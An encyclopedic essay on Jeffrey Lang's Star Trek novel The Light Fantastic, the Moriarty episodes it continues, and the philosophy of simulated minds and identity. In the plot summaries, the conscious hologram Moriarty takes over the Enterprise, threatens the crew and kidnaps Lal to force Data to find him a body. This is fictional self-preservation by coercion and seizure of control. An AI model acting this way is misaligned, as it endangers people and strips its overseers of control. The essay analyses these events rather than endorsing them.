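# Jeffrey Lang's The Light Fantastic: Professor Moriarty's Search for a Real Life

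## The novel and the television episodes it continues

*The Light Fantastic* is a science fiction novel by the American writer Jeffrey Lang. Pocket Books, part of Simon & Schuster, published it on 24 June 2014 as one of its many paperbacks continuing *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, the television series about the starship *Enterprise*-D and its captain, Jean-Luc Picard. The antagonist, Professor James Moriarty, is a conscious hologram based on the enemy Arthur Conan Doyle invented for Sherlock Holmes. A hologram of this kind is a simulated person made of light and force fields and run by a computer. Moriarty was created on a holodeck, a room that produces solid-seeming simulated places and people. He wants to exist outside it, which holodeck creations normally cannot do.

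Two television episodes, from 1988 and 1993, showed how Moriarty came to exist and how he twice put his case to Picard. At the end of the second, the crew tricked him into entering a simulation that he took for the real universe. Lang's novel is about what he does after he learns the truth. By then he has a grievance, and how justified it is depends on what Picard told him and when.

The book also continues the story of Data, an android (an artificial person with a physical body) who served as an officer under Picard. Simon & Schuster presents it as following Lang's *Immortal Coil* (2002) and *Cold Equations*, a 2012 trilogy by David Mack. The publisher lists it at 384 pages, while *FIRST LOOK*, the advance notice on the official *Star Trek* site, gave an expected length of 304.

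### "Elementary, Dear Data" (1988)

The first episode aired on 5 December 1988, early in the show's second season. Data likes to play Sherlock Holmes on the holodeck, with his friend Geordi La Forge, the ship's engineer, as Watson. But Data has memorised all the Holmes stories, so he recognises the plot and announces the solution almost as soon as Inspector Lestrade comes through the door, and La Forge storms out. The ship's doctor, Katherine Pulaski, overhears La Forge explaining to Data that the fun lies in not knowing, and declares that Data could never solve a Holmes mystery he hadn't read. Data accepts the challenge and asks the computer for a new story in the Holmes style. According to the episode guide on Fandom, the computer combines pieces of the old ones, and Data recognises those too.

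So La Forge words the next request himself, asking for an opponent "capable of defeating Data" when he means Holmes. The holodeck could easily produce a clever Victorian to challenge Holmes, but this opponent has to outthink Data. Swapna Krishna's *Who is Professor James Moriarty?*, a profile on the official site, explains that an ordinary holodeck character lacks the capacity to do that, so this one was given consciousness. The bridge crew notice a brief power surge, but nobody investigates it. In the simulated London, Moriarty remarks that he feels like a new man.

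Just before making his request, La Forge calls up the arch, the doorway from which users give the holodeck commands. Moriarty visibly notices it, though holodeck characters are not supposed to. The Fandom guide suggests this means he was already conscious before the request. It may equally be a staging mistake, since everything else in the episode treats the request as the cause of his consciousness.

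Moriarty has Pulaski kidnapped, learns to summon the arch himself and starts questioning the computer. When Data and La Forge track him to his laboratory in a warehouse, he hands Data a drawing of the *Enterprise*, which a man from the 1890s should not know about. Data leaves at once and tries to shut the program down, but finds that Moriarty controls it. The senior officers consider force, but Data and La Forge warn that either an infiltration or an attack on the holodeck's creations would endanger Pulaski. Meanwhile, Moriarty serves her tea and scones and builds a machine that can shake the whole ship.

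Picard puts on a top hat and enters the holodeck to talk to Moriarty, who has lost interest in beating anyone. Moriarty argues that he is alive, borrowing Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", and asks to go on existing. Picard doesn't dispute that he is alive, but says that holodeck matter cannot survive outside the holodeck and that nobody knows how to change this. Moriarty believes him. He gives up all his leverage by releasing Pulaski and returning control of the ship, and the computer stores his program.

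Accounts differ on what Moriarty got in return, and the difference matters for everything after. In *"Elementary, Dear Data" Turns 30*, Newbold reports that the crew promised to bring him back if anyone ever discovered a way to make holodeck matter permanent. According to Memory Alpha, the franchise's fan encyclopedia, Picard says that they would continue to try to find a way. Only the second promise obliges anyone to work on the problem, since a captain could keep the first by storing the program and waiting for news.

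The production team filmed a different ending, in which Picard lies when he tells Moriarty that leaving the holodeck is impossible. Maurice Hurley, a producer on the series, later explained the logic. Data had carried the drawing off the holodeck and the paper stayed intact. Holodeck matter should not be able to do that, so a safeguard must have failed, and Moriarty could leave as well. Picard works this out but keeps it to himself. Gene Roddenberry, the creator of *Star Trek*, removed the scene. According to Fandom, which cites a published history of the series, he did so because it made Picard look deceitful; according to Reactor's *Star Trek* (2011), an episode guide by the novelist Keith R.A. DeCandido, it was because Picard looked cruel. Hurley disagreed, because he thought the lie made Picard look clever and that one needed to be clever with Moriarty.

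The broadcast version therefore leaves the surviving paper unexplained. It also gives viewers no reason to doubt Picard's honesty or to think he could have freed Moriarty that day and chose not to.

### "Ship in a Bottle" (1993)

The sequel took four years because of a rights dispute. The producers had assumed that Holmes was in the public domain, but Conan Doyle's estate told Paramount that he was not. When the producer Jeri Taylor looked into the dispute again for the sixth season, according to DeCandido's *Star Trek* (2012), she found that the estate's real quarrel was over a 1985 film, *Young Sherlock Holmes*. The parties settled, and "Ship in a Bottle", by René Echevarria, aired on 26 January 1993.

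The episode opens with a small fault in Data's latest Holmes program, in which a character who should be left-handed is using his right hand. La Forge calls in Reginald Barclay, a nervous engineer, who finds some files in protected memory, runs them and meets Moriarty. Moriarty had been in storage for four years and was aware of time passing. Nobody had known that he would be, and Picard apologises when he hears of it, but Moriarty still regards it as imprisonment. After Barclay puts him back into storage and leaves to report, Moriarty switches himself on again.

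Picard, Data and Barclay go to see Moriarty. Picard tells him that the Federation's best minds have worked on the problem without success, but Moriarty doesn't believe him. Picard throws a book through the holodeck door, and it vanishes. Moriarty then declares that a conscious mind can leave by willing it, and he walks through the same door unharmed. The ship's doctor examines him and finds that he is human. Soon afterward, in the ship's lounge, he asks for Regina Bartholomew, a countess whom the holodeck's programming supplied as the love of his life, to be made conscious and brought out of the holodeck too. Picard refuses to rush because no one understands how Moriarty got out. Moriarty, whom Picard has asked to be patient before, seizes control of the ship, which is observing the collision of two planets. He gives the crew five hours to comply before the collision destroys them all.

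Data and Barclay try to move a holodeck chair into the real world with the transporter, which beams people and objects from place to place, but the chair falls apart. Data checks the transporter's log and finds it empty, as if the attempt had never happened. Then he notices La Forge working with his left hand. Data throws him something, and he catches it with that hand too. The real La Forge is right-handed, and Barclay had been called in because the holodeck was getting the handedness of simulated people wrong.

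Data concludes that they never left the holodeck, and neither did Moriarty. Moriarty built a simulated *Enterprise* around the exit and let the three real people walk into it with him. The doctor who pronounced him human and the officers on the bridge were simulations. Picard has just spoken his command codes aloud to what he thought was his own ship's computer, and Moriarty uses them to take over the real *Enterprise*. He then begins bargaining with its first officer, William Riker.

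Picard deceives Moriarty in return. He tells the Countess, whom Moriarty has by now made conscious, that adjusting the transporter would let holodeck matter survive outside the holodeck. She believes this false claim and passes it on to Moriarty, who orders Riker to try it. The couple are transported to what seems to be the real ship, demand a shuttle and fly away. Once they are clear, Moriarty returns control of the *Enterprise*. The Riker who saw them off was another simulation. Picard had programmed a second simulated ship inside the first, and the shuttle never left the simulation.

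Barclay then takes out the module still running the program and connects it to a unit with enough active memory to last the pair a lifetime. This is the memory cube in Lang's novel; the publisher calls it a "memory solid". The ship's counsellor observes that Picard did give Moriarty what he wanted. Picard muses that he and his crew may also be a simulation in a device on somebody's table.

The 1993 episode uses a different version of the lie that Roddenberry cut in 1988. Picard has a better excuse this time, because Moriarty deceived him first and was threatening to kill everyone aboard, and as far as anyone knew there was still no real way to let him out. But the arrangement lasts only as long as Moriarty never finds out and nothing happens to the box.

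According to Memory Alpha, the show's writers Echevarria, Ronald D. Moore and Brannon Braga wanted to bring Moriarty back in the seventh season. Echevarria no longer remembered the pitch exactly, but thought that Moriarty would have realised he had been duped, escaped from the module and threatened the ship again. Michael Piller, who ran the writing staff, rejected the idea because he thought the character would never get a better ending. Lang used a similar premise twenty years later.

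### How Data and Lal come to be alive

The novel needs Data alive, but he sacrificed himself to save his crewmates in the film *Star Trek: Nemesis* (2002). The tie-in novels brought him back, and Lang had unintentionally laid some of the groundwork in *Immortal Coil*, published the same year as the film. In that book, Data mourns Juliana Tainer, whom he regards as his mother, and discovers a hidden history of artificial intelligence that reaches far into the galaxy's past. Joshua Edelglass's *Star Trek*, a review of *The Light Fantastic*, describes Mack's trilogy as a direct sequel to *Immortal Coil*. In the trilogy, Data's creator, Noonien Soong, turns out to have been living in an android body, and he gives up his life so that Data can live again in it.

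Data then revives his daughter, Lal. He built her in the television episode "The Offspring", and she died in the same episode. Her positronic brain, a fictional type of artificial brain that Data also has, survived, and in *Cold Equations* he gets it working again. He resigns from Starfleet, the service that runs the *Enterprise*, and settles with Lal on Orion Prime because Soong had built up a casino business there. In Edelglass's reading, Data runs the business largely to keep some part of his father alive. It also makes him rich and gives him a place to keep Lal safe, whether or not she wants him to.

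Lang had not published any *Star Trek* fiction since a short story in 2006. Less Accurate Grandmother's *Star Trek* (2023), a blog review of the novel, offers the guess that he returned because the editors had let Mack use *Immortal Coil* for a trilogy and owed Lang, its author, a turn. Lang talked about the book's origins on a podcast in August 2014. The programme notes for Literary Treks' *Jeffrey Lang* (2014) list the topics, including whether the television series *Sherlock* had inspired parts of the concept and how far dealing with an adolescent shapes Data's new life. One segment is titled "Written By a Dad". *The Light Fantastic* (2014), a review by someone who took part in an interview with Lang for the same podcast, reports that Lang said his editor, Margaret Clark, called the story a "nice dessert" after *The Fall*, a run of heavier political novels.

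### The plot in outline

The novel opens in November 2385, about a year after *Cold Equations*, with Data disguised as a short-order cook in a diner. It then jumps back and forth in time. Moriarty and the Countess have spent years travelling a universe that exists only in the memory cube. When the *Enterprise*-D crashes, in the film *Star Trek Generations* (1994), the damage to the cube erases their two daughters, and they learn where they really are. Moriarty finds a way to reach out of the cube into the physical world. He kidnaps Lal and her companion Alice, an android from the planet where the swindler Harry Mudd was stranded in the original 1960s series. He then demands that Data find bodies for him and the Countess. Data and La Forge search the galaxy for Lal and for something that would satisfy Moriarty. They have limited time because, as Goodreads reviewer Patrick Hayes explains, Lal's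 memory still overloads and she needs regular treatment from Data to remain herself. By the end, according to Memory Alpha, Moriarty and the Countess have their bodies and their daughters back.

Most readers liked the novel, and 484 of its 675 Goodreads ratings are four or five stars. The most common complaint is that it relies too heavily on earlier books and episodes. One Goodreads reviewer, Michael, who had skipped the *Cold Equations* trilogy, could follow the story but felt throughout that he was missing something.

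## Moriarty's simulated world and why he wants to leave it

In "Ship in a Bottle", Moriarty at first asks for fairly little. TrekCore, a fan site that collects dialogue from the series, quotes him asking only to "be allowed to explore this new world" and wondering what sea the *Enterprise* sails. The view of space from the ship's lounge overwhelms him. In DeCandido's account, he is thrilled that he could travel the whole galaxy, then realises how alone he is, so he asks for the Countess. The lounge was part of Moriarty's own fake ship, so some of the wonder was presumably an act. But as soon as he thinks he is free, he takes the Countess and flies off to explore. For a while, he had the travel and company he wanted in the memory cube.

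### Life in the cube

Lang tells this part of the story in flashbacks. Edelglass notes that these keep returning to the years after the couple's departure. The couple believe they are crossing the real galaxy, and they marry and have two daughters.

The timing of all this is unclear. Memory Beta, a fan encyclopedia that includes the tie-in fiction, dates Moriarty's release from storage to 2369, and the *Enterprise*-D crashes in 2371, so only about two years pass outside the cube before the disaster. Time may have run faster inside, since a simulation can run at any speed its hardware allows and the people in it would have no way of noticing.

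Readers disagree about whether the novel needed so much backstory. Patrick Hayes, on Goodreads, thought the plot made Moriarty sympathetic enough without it, while Less Accurate Grandmother enjoyed it and called it a tragic tale. The flashbacks seem useful, because readers who met Moriarty only after the crash would take the cube for a miserable place from the start and have little sense of what he had lost there.

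### The crash and the daughters

Fans had wondered about the cube since the ship carrying it was wrecked in *Star Trek Generations*. A listener commenting on Mission Log's *Ship in a Bottle*, a podcast episode about the 1993 story, asks what rights Moriarty would have if the cube survived. On the book site StoryGraph, the reviewer frakalot remarks that Lang had evidently wondered about Moriarty's fate too.

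In the novel, the cube survives with serious damage. According to the Goodreads reviewer Jimyanni, who gives the fullest explanation, the crash briefly cut the cube's power, which spoiled the illusion, and the machine then permanently cannibalised parts of the simulated universe, including the daughters, to keep Moriarty and the Countess alive.

A power cut alone needn't have done this. Another Mission Log listener describes returning to a video game after five years and realising that its world had stayed unchanged on the disc. A simulation that stops and restarts with its data intact loses nothing, and its inhabitants wouldn't notice the gap. The couple's trouble was that the cube no longer had enough power to run everything in it. If Jimyanni is right, its programming gave priority to the two people Barclay had put there and treated their children as no more important than the scenery.

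It is unclear whether the girls were conscious. The Countess became conscious only because Moriarty insisted on it. Canavan, another of Mission Log's listeners, objects that the episodes make this far too easy. On this argument, if the holodeck can produce a mind as a by-product of a request for a good opponent, presumably anyone could order one. By the same reasoning, the cube could have made the girls conscious too. The StoryGraph reviewer brettt writes that Moriarty wants real lives for himself and the Countess, including "real children", which suggests that the lost daughters did not count as real. But Alejandro, on Goodreads, reads the novel as a story about parents who would do anything to get their daughters back, holograms included. The ending favours Alejandro's reading, since Memory Alpha reports that the couple recover their daughters.

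Only TV Tropes' *Star Trek The Light Fantastic* reports a second disruption, during the events of *Immortal Coil*. According to its summary, Moriarty says that both disruptions felt like being folded in half, and that each time he expected the universe to cease to exist and chaos followed.

A second disruption might explain why reviewers describe the loss differently. Hayes writes that the couple's whole world, including their daughters, collapsed in the crash, and brettt also writes that the crash erased the girls. Sud666, on Goodreads, writes that the family "begins to disappear" after the damage and that Moriarty acts to prevent something worse. Perhaps the girls vanished at once and the rest of the world kept deteriorating. Edelglass describes Moriarty as desperate by the time he escapes. If TV Tropes is right, he had reason to be, because his universe had nearly ended twice and he could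 not prevent it from happening again.

### How he finds out

Michael, on Goodreads, links the crash to Moriarty's discovery that he is inside a computer and that life there can be delicate. Less Accurate Grandmother describes a more gradual disillusionment with his universe. Both could be true, since the shock may have led him to look for other faults. He was also unusually well placed to recognise them, having once built a fake *Enterprise* himself.

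Reviewers mention the loss of colour in Moriarty's damaged world only in passing. Less Accurate Grandmother calls the treatment of colour there "very evocative", and a Goodreads reviewer picks out "her regaining color" as a moving scene. "Her" is most likely the Countess, whose conversation with Lal the reviewer has just mentioned. If so, the fading affected the people in the cube as well as the places, and Moriarty had to watch it happen to his wife after losing both children. The fault is plausible for a simulation, because a machine short of resources could drop colour and keep everything else running.

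Edelglass points out that the Countess didn't have much to do on television in 1993. She matters much more in the novel, where she has lost the same daughters and universe as her husband, and he wants a body for her too.

When Moriarty first contacts Data, in the novel's opening chapter, he says "I need a body", and specifies a solid one like Data's, though perhaps a bit taller. He has just taken Data's daughter, but he doesn't mention a wife or children of his own, though that is the fact most likely to make Data, as a father, sympathise with him.

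### "I think, therefore I am"

In making his demands, Moriarty assumes that he is a person and not just a very good imitation of one. He takes his argument for this from Descartes. In the 1988 episode he asks Picard whether "cogito ergo sum" is the definition of life, but in the 1993 episode he states it as a fact and walks out of the holodeck. MetaFilter's rewatch thread on the second episode notes the change and treats the later version as the start of his misdirection.

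The 1988 question goes beyond what Descartes was trying to prove. In the *Meditations* (1641), he looks for something he can't doubt. He imagines that a powerful deceiver has faked the entire physical world, including Descartes's own body, and concludes that he must still exist because the deceiver has to have someone to deceive. This establishes that there is a thinker, but not that the thinker is alive. Moriarty needs the further premise that thinking is enough to make him alive. That premise seems fair if the issue is how Picard ought to treat him, since Picard has obligations to a mind that can suffer in storage, whether or not a biologist would call it alive.

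The argument also can make only Moriarty certain that he thinks. Picard just hears a holodeck character say so, and a holodeck could give that line to a character with no mind, so Picard has to judge by behaviour. Moriarty learned to summon the arch and lost interest in beating Data. This isn't proof that he thinks, but a script for a Victorian villain wouldn't have included either.

Dave Steph Taylor, a Mission Log listener, asks whether Moriarty is really the *Enterprise*'s computer trying to escape. The eighteenth-century physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg made a related objection to Descartes. He argued that Descartes could say that thinking was going on, but not that an "I" was doing it. Taylor's suggestion was hard to rule out in 1988, because the ship's computer produced everything Moriarty said and did. It is much less plausible after 1993, because Barclay moved Moriarty to separate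 hardware and Moriarty was still himself after the crash wrecked the ship.

The 1993 version of the argument is bad, because a mind's existence doesn't show where it can go. Moriarty knew this, since he had built the corridor he was stepping into and recited the Latin as part of the trick. Then Picard tricked him in turn, and he ended up in the situation Descartes had imagined. He was wrong about the stars, the shuttle and what his own hands were made of, though still right that he existed. But he couldn't have used the argument to find out whether his world was real, and it doesn't show that he needs a body. Descartes himself thought that a mind could exist without one.

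The novel largely takes Moriarty's consciousness for granted. Less Accurate Grandmother observes that Lang concentrates on what the characters think, so readers get the inside view that Picard never had. brettt considers this a cheat, because the story gives its artificial people real feelings, as any story does with its characters, and so adds nothing to the debate. The objection is fair if the book is meant to prove that a program could be conscious, but it matters less if the question is what a conscious program could reasonably complain about.

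### What a body would cure

Moriarty complains that Picard deceived him, that he can't leave his simulated world, and that this world depends on a machine other people neglect. The story tends not to separate these complaints.

Sud666's review mistakenly describes the end of "Ship in a Bottle" as a deal in which Moriarty got a section of the computer's memory to call his own. Some viewers wish there had been a deal. Matt Bell, commenting at Mission Log, liked the podcast's suggestion that Picard might have presented the choices and let Moriarty decide. Under a deal like that, nobody would have deceived Moriarty, but he would still have been confined to the cube, and he would still have lost his daughters in the crash.

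The deception is the hardest of the three to assess. Before Picard tricks him, Moriarty says he can't bear to be "trapped in a world I know to be nothing but illusion". Picard's solution left him in such a world and removed only his knowledge that it was an illusion. If that knowledge was all that made the world unbearable, Moriarty had nothing to complain about until the crash.

A thought experiment in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) helps explain what Moriarty lacked, though Lang isn't known to have had it in mind. Nozick imagined a machine that would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing it was all really happening. He thought we have good reason not to plug in for life, because we want to do things and not merely feel as if we were doing them, and because we want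 contact with a reality that people didn't make. On this view, Picard wronged Moriarty even during the happy years, since Moriarty wanted to explore the galaxy and never did. But Nozick's machine provides only the experience of having company, whereas the Countess was really there and as conscious as Moriarty was, so their marriage was real even though they lived it in a simulation.

In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers argues that simulated objects are real objects made of data, and that people can live good lives among them. If he is right, the stars were real too, and the crash destroyed real places and real children, which makes Moriarty's loss worse and his talk of "illusion" less convincing. Moriarty was still wrong to think he was flying through the same space as the *Enterprise*, since Chalmers accepts that someone who enters a simulation without knowing it can have false beliefs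 about their surroundings.

Whichever philosopher is right, learning the truth corrects a false belief, and Moriarty learns the truth before he contacts Data. Having a body wouldn't protect him from being fooled again, since Picard, Data and Barclay all had bodies when he fooled them.

Confinement is a better reason for Moriarty to want a real life. When Data says he thought Moriarty was still "residing" in the memory core at the Daystrom Institute, a research centre, Moriarty answers that he might have chosen "imprisoned" or even "languishing". In *The Path to 2409*, a separate storyline on the *Star Trek* website, Starfleet still holds him in 2393. According to Memory Beta's summary, the Soong Foundation sues for custody of his program, Starfleet's attorneys cite security, and a lawyer also calls his confinement "imprisonment without a trial".

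A physical body would let Moriarty leave his simulated world, but there are other ways out. A Mission Log listener called The Bengineer proposes building a holodeck into a real shuttle, installing the couple's program there and giving them some control over the craft. They could then have explored the real galaxy, as Moriarty asked to do in 1993, without either of them having a body. By the time Moriarty speaks to Data, he has already found a partial way out and says he is no longer at the institute. But holograms need equipment to project them, and even the recorded Moriarty in Data's living room depends on an emitter on the floor. A solid body would let Moriarty go where there are no emitters.

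Moriarty's most serious complaint, which arose from the crash, is that he depends on neglected hardware, and a body would only partly solve this. An android body is also hardware and can fail. Lal has one and still needs regular treatment from Data. But Moriarty could look after his own body, and nobody could put it on a shelf and forget about it. It would not help anyone still in the cube. If he alone had had a body when the ship crashed, his daughters would still have vanished. A backup copy or a reliable power supply might have saved them, but either would have meant depending on the *Enterprise* crew, who, as Edelglass points out, had by then forgotten about him twice.

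## The search for a body and how it ends

Simon & Schuster's summary calls Moriarty's way out of the cube a "siphon" into the real world, where he exists as "a being of light and thought". The opening chapter shows something less mystical, close to ordinary holodeck technology. The emitter in Data's living room projects a recording of Moriarty in a morning jacket with a gold watch chain. The recording can answer Data's questions, so Moriarty must have left a program behind to produce his replies.

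Moriarty can do a great deal in this state, but he can't make himself a body, so he needs Data. Data lives in disguise on Orion Prime because Orions guard their privacy and hardly anybody there records passers-by, yet Moriarty found his house and took two androids from it. He knows that Data died, came back to life and left Starfleet. He has calculated how long Data would need to trace the message, and he ends it in time. How he managed the kidnapping is less clear. StoryGraph reviewer brettt puts it down to "tricks of technology and plot contrivance", and Less Accurate Grandmother finished the book without quite knowing where Moriarty had taken his captives.

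Accounts of Moriarty's demand differ. In the opening chapter, he asks for one body, for himself. When Data wonders where he is supposed to find it, Moriarty replies that this is "not my problem at all", but he doesn't threaten to take anyone's body. According to both brettt and Memory Alpha, he wants two bodies, one of them for the Countess. In the publisher's summary, he is looking for an android body to keep, even if that means "evicting the current owner", and even if the owner is Data. The back cover, as quoted in *The Light Fantastic*, the 2014 review, omits the words about eviction but still names Data as a possible target.

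### Data and La Forge's search

Data fetches La Forge from Earth in his own ship, the *Archeus*, which has a sarcastic artificial intelligence called Shakti. According to TV Tropes, he lands in San Francisco without a permit and lets Shakti deal with the enormous fines. The two friends then look for Moriarty's hiding place and a body at the same time, so they can either rescue Lal or trade the body for her. Jay, on Goodreads, compares the search to a "cosmic scavenger hunt".

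Data has to search for a way to move an existing person into an android, because Moriarty already has a mind and memories that he wants to keep. Data didn't need to do this when he built Lal, since she started life in her body. Two episodes of the original 1960s series had shown people who claimed to have such a method.

In "What Are Little Girls Made Of?" (1966), the archaeologist Roger Korby has found android-making machinery that an extinct civilisation left in the caverns of a frozen planet. He straps Captain Kirk to one side of a large turntable and puts a blank humanoid form on the other. As the table spins, the form becomes a copy of Kirk with Kirk's memories. Korby says he could have transferred Kirk's consciousness too by continuing the process. He had done this to himself when he was dying of cold. He insists that he is still Korby, but his fiancée no longer believes it. After Korby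 destroys himself, Kirk reports that Dr Korby was never there.

"I, Mudd" (1967) takes place on a planet of androids whose makers came from another galaxy and died out. The androids serve Harry Mudd but won't let him leave. They can make bodies in large numbers, including hundreds of identical women called Alice, and they tempt Kirk's communications officer, Uhura, with an android body that would never grow old.

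Neither technology quite suits Moriarty. Korby's turntable copied a man lying on it, and the androids offered to move a human brain into a new body. Moriarty is a program with neither a body nor a brain, so somebody would have to adapt the equipment for him. Mudd's planet does have plenty of bodies, though. Michael, on Goodreads, thought Lang handled this link to the old series well.

### The Doctor and Vic Fontaine

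Data and La Forge also talk to two holograms who have made lives for themselves. The Doctor, from *Star Trek: Voyager*, is a medical program who became a full member of his ship's crew. Vic Fontaine, from *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, is a singer in a simulated 1960s Las Vegas who knows he is a hologram and doesn't mind. In the novel, he is hiding from dangerous people in a seedy motel inside his own program.

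In a sense, the Doctor came from Moriarty. According to Memory Alpha, Jeri Taylor wrote "Holo-Moriarty" in her notes for *Voyager* in July 1993, six months after "Ship in a Bottle" aired. The producers briefly considered making Moriarty a regular, but they couldn't see why anyone would take him along, so they kept the idea of a hologram who knows what he is and made him a doctor.

The Doctor also has a mobile emitter, which seems to solve Moriarty's problem. He wears it on his sleeve, and it projects him wherever he goes. With one each, Moriarty and the Countess could have gone out to explore the galaxy. None of the reviewers who mention the Doctor says why the novel rules this out, if it gives a reason. One practical reason may be that, in *Voyager*, the emitter came from the twenty-ninth century and the crew had only one. Moriarty would also still have been a program in a small device,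 although he could have carried it himself.

David R. George III's later novel *The Long Mirage* (2017) is set in January 2386, two months after Lang's opening. Alvaro Zinos-Amaro (2020) recounts in his *Deep Space Nine Reread* that Vic's friend Morn gets hold of twenty-ninth-century specifications and has an emitter built for Vic with the technology of his own time. This attracts the interest of the Department of Temporal Investigations, which polices time travel. The emitter helps save Vic's life, but it "doesn't really take", and he goes back to his simulated world and settles in France. Vic compares the device to a life preserver and doubts that it could be "a way of life". He was never as unhappy in a simulation as Moriarty was, perhaps because nobody had lied to him about living in one.

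Less Accurate Grandmother found the two conversations in Lang's book redundant and would have kept only one. The two holograms represent different choices, though, because the Doctor can leave the holodeck and Vic is content to stay.

### The body Data already has

Moriarty asks for a body like Data's, but Data has his only because Soong gave it up. Before he died in *Nemesis*, Data copied his memories into B-4, an earlier and much simpler android that Soong had built. According to Memory Alpha, Soong later set out to build Data a new body, but a Borg invasion and a sudden attack by the Breen, another enemy of the Federation, kept him from finishing it. He instead moved the memories from B-4 into his own body.

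Data thus came back in a body that a person had to give up, as Moriarty would if he evicted someone, but Soong knew what he was doing and chose it. Moriarty could take an unoccupied body without wronging anybody except the two hostages he took to get it. If Data offered his own body in exchange for Lal, his offer would resemble Soong's gift, since each father would be giving up his life for his child. But Moriarty would have forced the choice on Data by threatening her, so Data's agreement wouldn't make the exchange fair.

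Some other *Star Trek* stories are less careful about how they bring Data back. In the comic *Countdown*, he returns by imprinting himself on B-4's programming, and in *The Autobiography of Jean-Luc Picard* the godlike being Q restores him in B-4's body over Picard's objections. Memory Alpha's summaries don't mention anyone asking B-4's permission. The novels that led to Lang's gave B-4's rights more weight. In *Greater than the Sum*, the Federation Council grants B-4 the right to choose his own fate.

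### Is he still Data?

Soong's gift also left Data with Soong's memories. In *Cold Equations*, Data denies that he has been resurrected. He says he no longer wants to return to Starfleet, because he now understands how Soong felt about his son not continuing his work. La Forge thinks he is still Data in every way that matters, because they are still friends and Data still tends to avoid contractions.

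In *The Light Fantastic*, La Forge is much less confident that the revived Data is the friend he knew. This Data has permanent emotions, lies easily and will break the law to get Lal back. TV Tropes describes La Forge as so increasingly disturbed by him that their friendship may not survive. For one Goodreads reviewer, the most poignant moment is when La Forge realises that a Data has come back, but perhaps not his. According to a review on the blog Bibliotica, Data himself says he isn't certain how much of him is himself and how much is left over from Soong.

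Readers were similarly divided. John Yelverton, on Goodreads, thought the moral ambiguity was untrue to the character. Edelglass found Data the same in many ways and quite different in many others, and liked the balance. *The Light Fantastic* explicitly raises the question of whether this is Data, and the answer given is "no... and yes".

Lang and the hosts of Literary Treks discussed whether Data might be "an android version of a Trill". Some members of the Trill species carry a symbiont, a long-lived creature that passes from host to host and keeps the memories of each. *Deep Space Nine* treats every new host as a new person who remembers being the earlier ones. On that view, the man in Lang's novel is neither the old Data nor Soong, and La Forge is right to feel that he has to get to know this man again. The comparison is imperfect because a Trill host has a personality before the symbiont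 arrives and keeps it afterwards. In the novel, Soong occupied the body before, and the person who wakes up in it thinks of himself, with reservations, as Data.

Memory alone can't settle whether the revived android is Data. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people remain the same person over time through consciousness of their past, so a prince who woke in a cobbler's body with all his princely thoughts would still be the prince. By that test the revived android is Data, but he also remembers Soong's life, so he would be Soong too. La Forge's evidence in *Cold Equations* is better because it concerns how Data behaves and whom he cares about, but both have changed by *The Light Fantastic*.

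Moriarty's own move raises a simpler version of the question. If a machine copies his program into an android while the original keeps running, there will be two Moriartys, one of them still in the cube. He doesn't seem to worry about this. Barclay has moved him between computers before, and he regards himself as the same man.

### Lal's treatments

Lal's case shows that having a body doesn't solve everything. BreezeWiki's *Lal* recounts that a cascade failure in her neural net killed her in "The Offspring", soon after she developed emotions that Data lacked. Data restored her consciousness in 2384 with the help of Flint, an immortal man, but she still needs his treatments.

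As Patrick Hayes points out, Moriarty doesn't know this when he takes Lal. He thinks he can wait until Data delivers, but Lal may die first, leaving him with nothing to bargain with. Even with a body, she depends more directly on one person than Moriarty ever did in the cube. Data also relied on La Forge for most of his repairs on the *Enterprise*. But unlike Moriarty in his cube, Lal and Data depend on people who see them often and care whether they keep working.

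### How it ends

Data defeats Moriarty by deceiving him, as Picard did in 1993. Less Accurate Grandmother thought this happened surprisingly easily, and it seems careless of Moriarty to fall for a second trick after he lost so much to the first. This time, though, he gets what he asked for, and his daughters, whom Memory Alpha names as Sophia and Gladys, also return. Less Accurate Grandmother was glad that he didn't suffer for what he had done.

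The bodies may well come from Mudd's planet. Daniel Kukwa, on Goodreads, mentions hints that Moriarty has discovered something there, and no reviewer describes anyone losing a body to him or the Countess. The daughters' return is harder to explain. If the crash erased them, restoring them would require a surviving copy or a reconstruction, and a reconstruction might only produce two new girls who resembled them. Memory Alpha doesn't specify which it was, or whether the girls have bodies too.

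Many readers felt that all this came too fast. Vladimir Ghinculov complained on Goodreads that the first 85% of the book moves slowly without Data meeting Moriarty, and that nearly everything important then happens in about fifty pages. Another reviewer there felt that the plot was resolved "off-screen". Hayes found the last chapter too neat, though he pointed out that the television episodes sometimes ended like that. The complaint about speed seems more serious, because Moriarty has wanted a body since 1988 and readers presumably want to see how he gets it.

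Lang leaves one matter open. After looking into the history of Mudd's androids, Moriarty suspects a new threat and invites Data to help him investigate it. The review *The Light Fantastic* praises this ambiguity and expresses hope for more of both characters, and Bibliotica's reviewer wanted a whole series of mysteries for Data and La Forge. Neither hope was fulfilled, and although Data appeared in later novels, he was never a main character again as far as Less Accurate Grandmother knows.

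### Later novels and *Star Trek: Picard*

New television series overtook the novels before anyone continued this story. The *Coda* trilogy ended the novels' shared storyline in 2021. Its authors thought this was necessary because of shows such as *Star Trek: Picard*, according to TrekNews's review of the final volume (2021). Women at Warp lists Data and Lal among the characters readers had to say goodbye to.

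*Picard* tells a different story about Data. In its first season, set in 2399, Picard finds him conscious inside a simulation, twenty years after his death. Data knows where he is but, unlike Moriarty in much the same position, doesn't ask for a body. He asks Picard to end the simulation because he wants to live knowing that his life is finite, and Picard does so.

In "The Bounty" (2023), Riker and two companions break into Daystrom Station in 2401 and meet a hostile Moriarty. According to Memory Alpha, this Moriarty is a projection created by the station's security system, an android that has recognised Riker and is trying to communicate. *It's Always Life or Death* (2023), a recap on Tor.com, describes the android as another body built by a member of the Soong family that holds what remains of Data, Lal, B-4 and Data's malicious brother Lore. The real Moriarty's fate doesn't come up.

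On screen, Data is dead throughout 2385 and Lal has no body of her own. Both facts contradict Lang's novel, in which Data is cooking breakfasts on Orion Prime that year. The projection alone wouldn't contradict the novel, since a Moriarty with a body could be living anywhere by 2401.

The series does raise some of the same problems. In "Surrender" (2023), Lore tries to evict Data from the body they share, and Simon & Schuster's summary attributes the same kind of eviction to Moriarty. According to Tor.com's recap (2023), Data is losing when he gives Lore his memories. This stops the takeover, but the Data who emerges has mannerisms from Lore, Lal and B-4, so his friends again have to get used to a Data who is partly other people.

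## What the artificial characters owe one another

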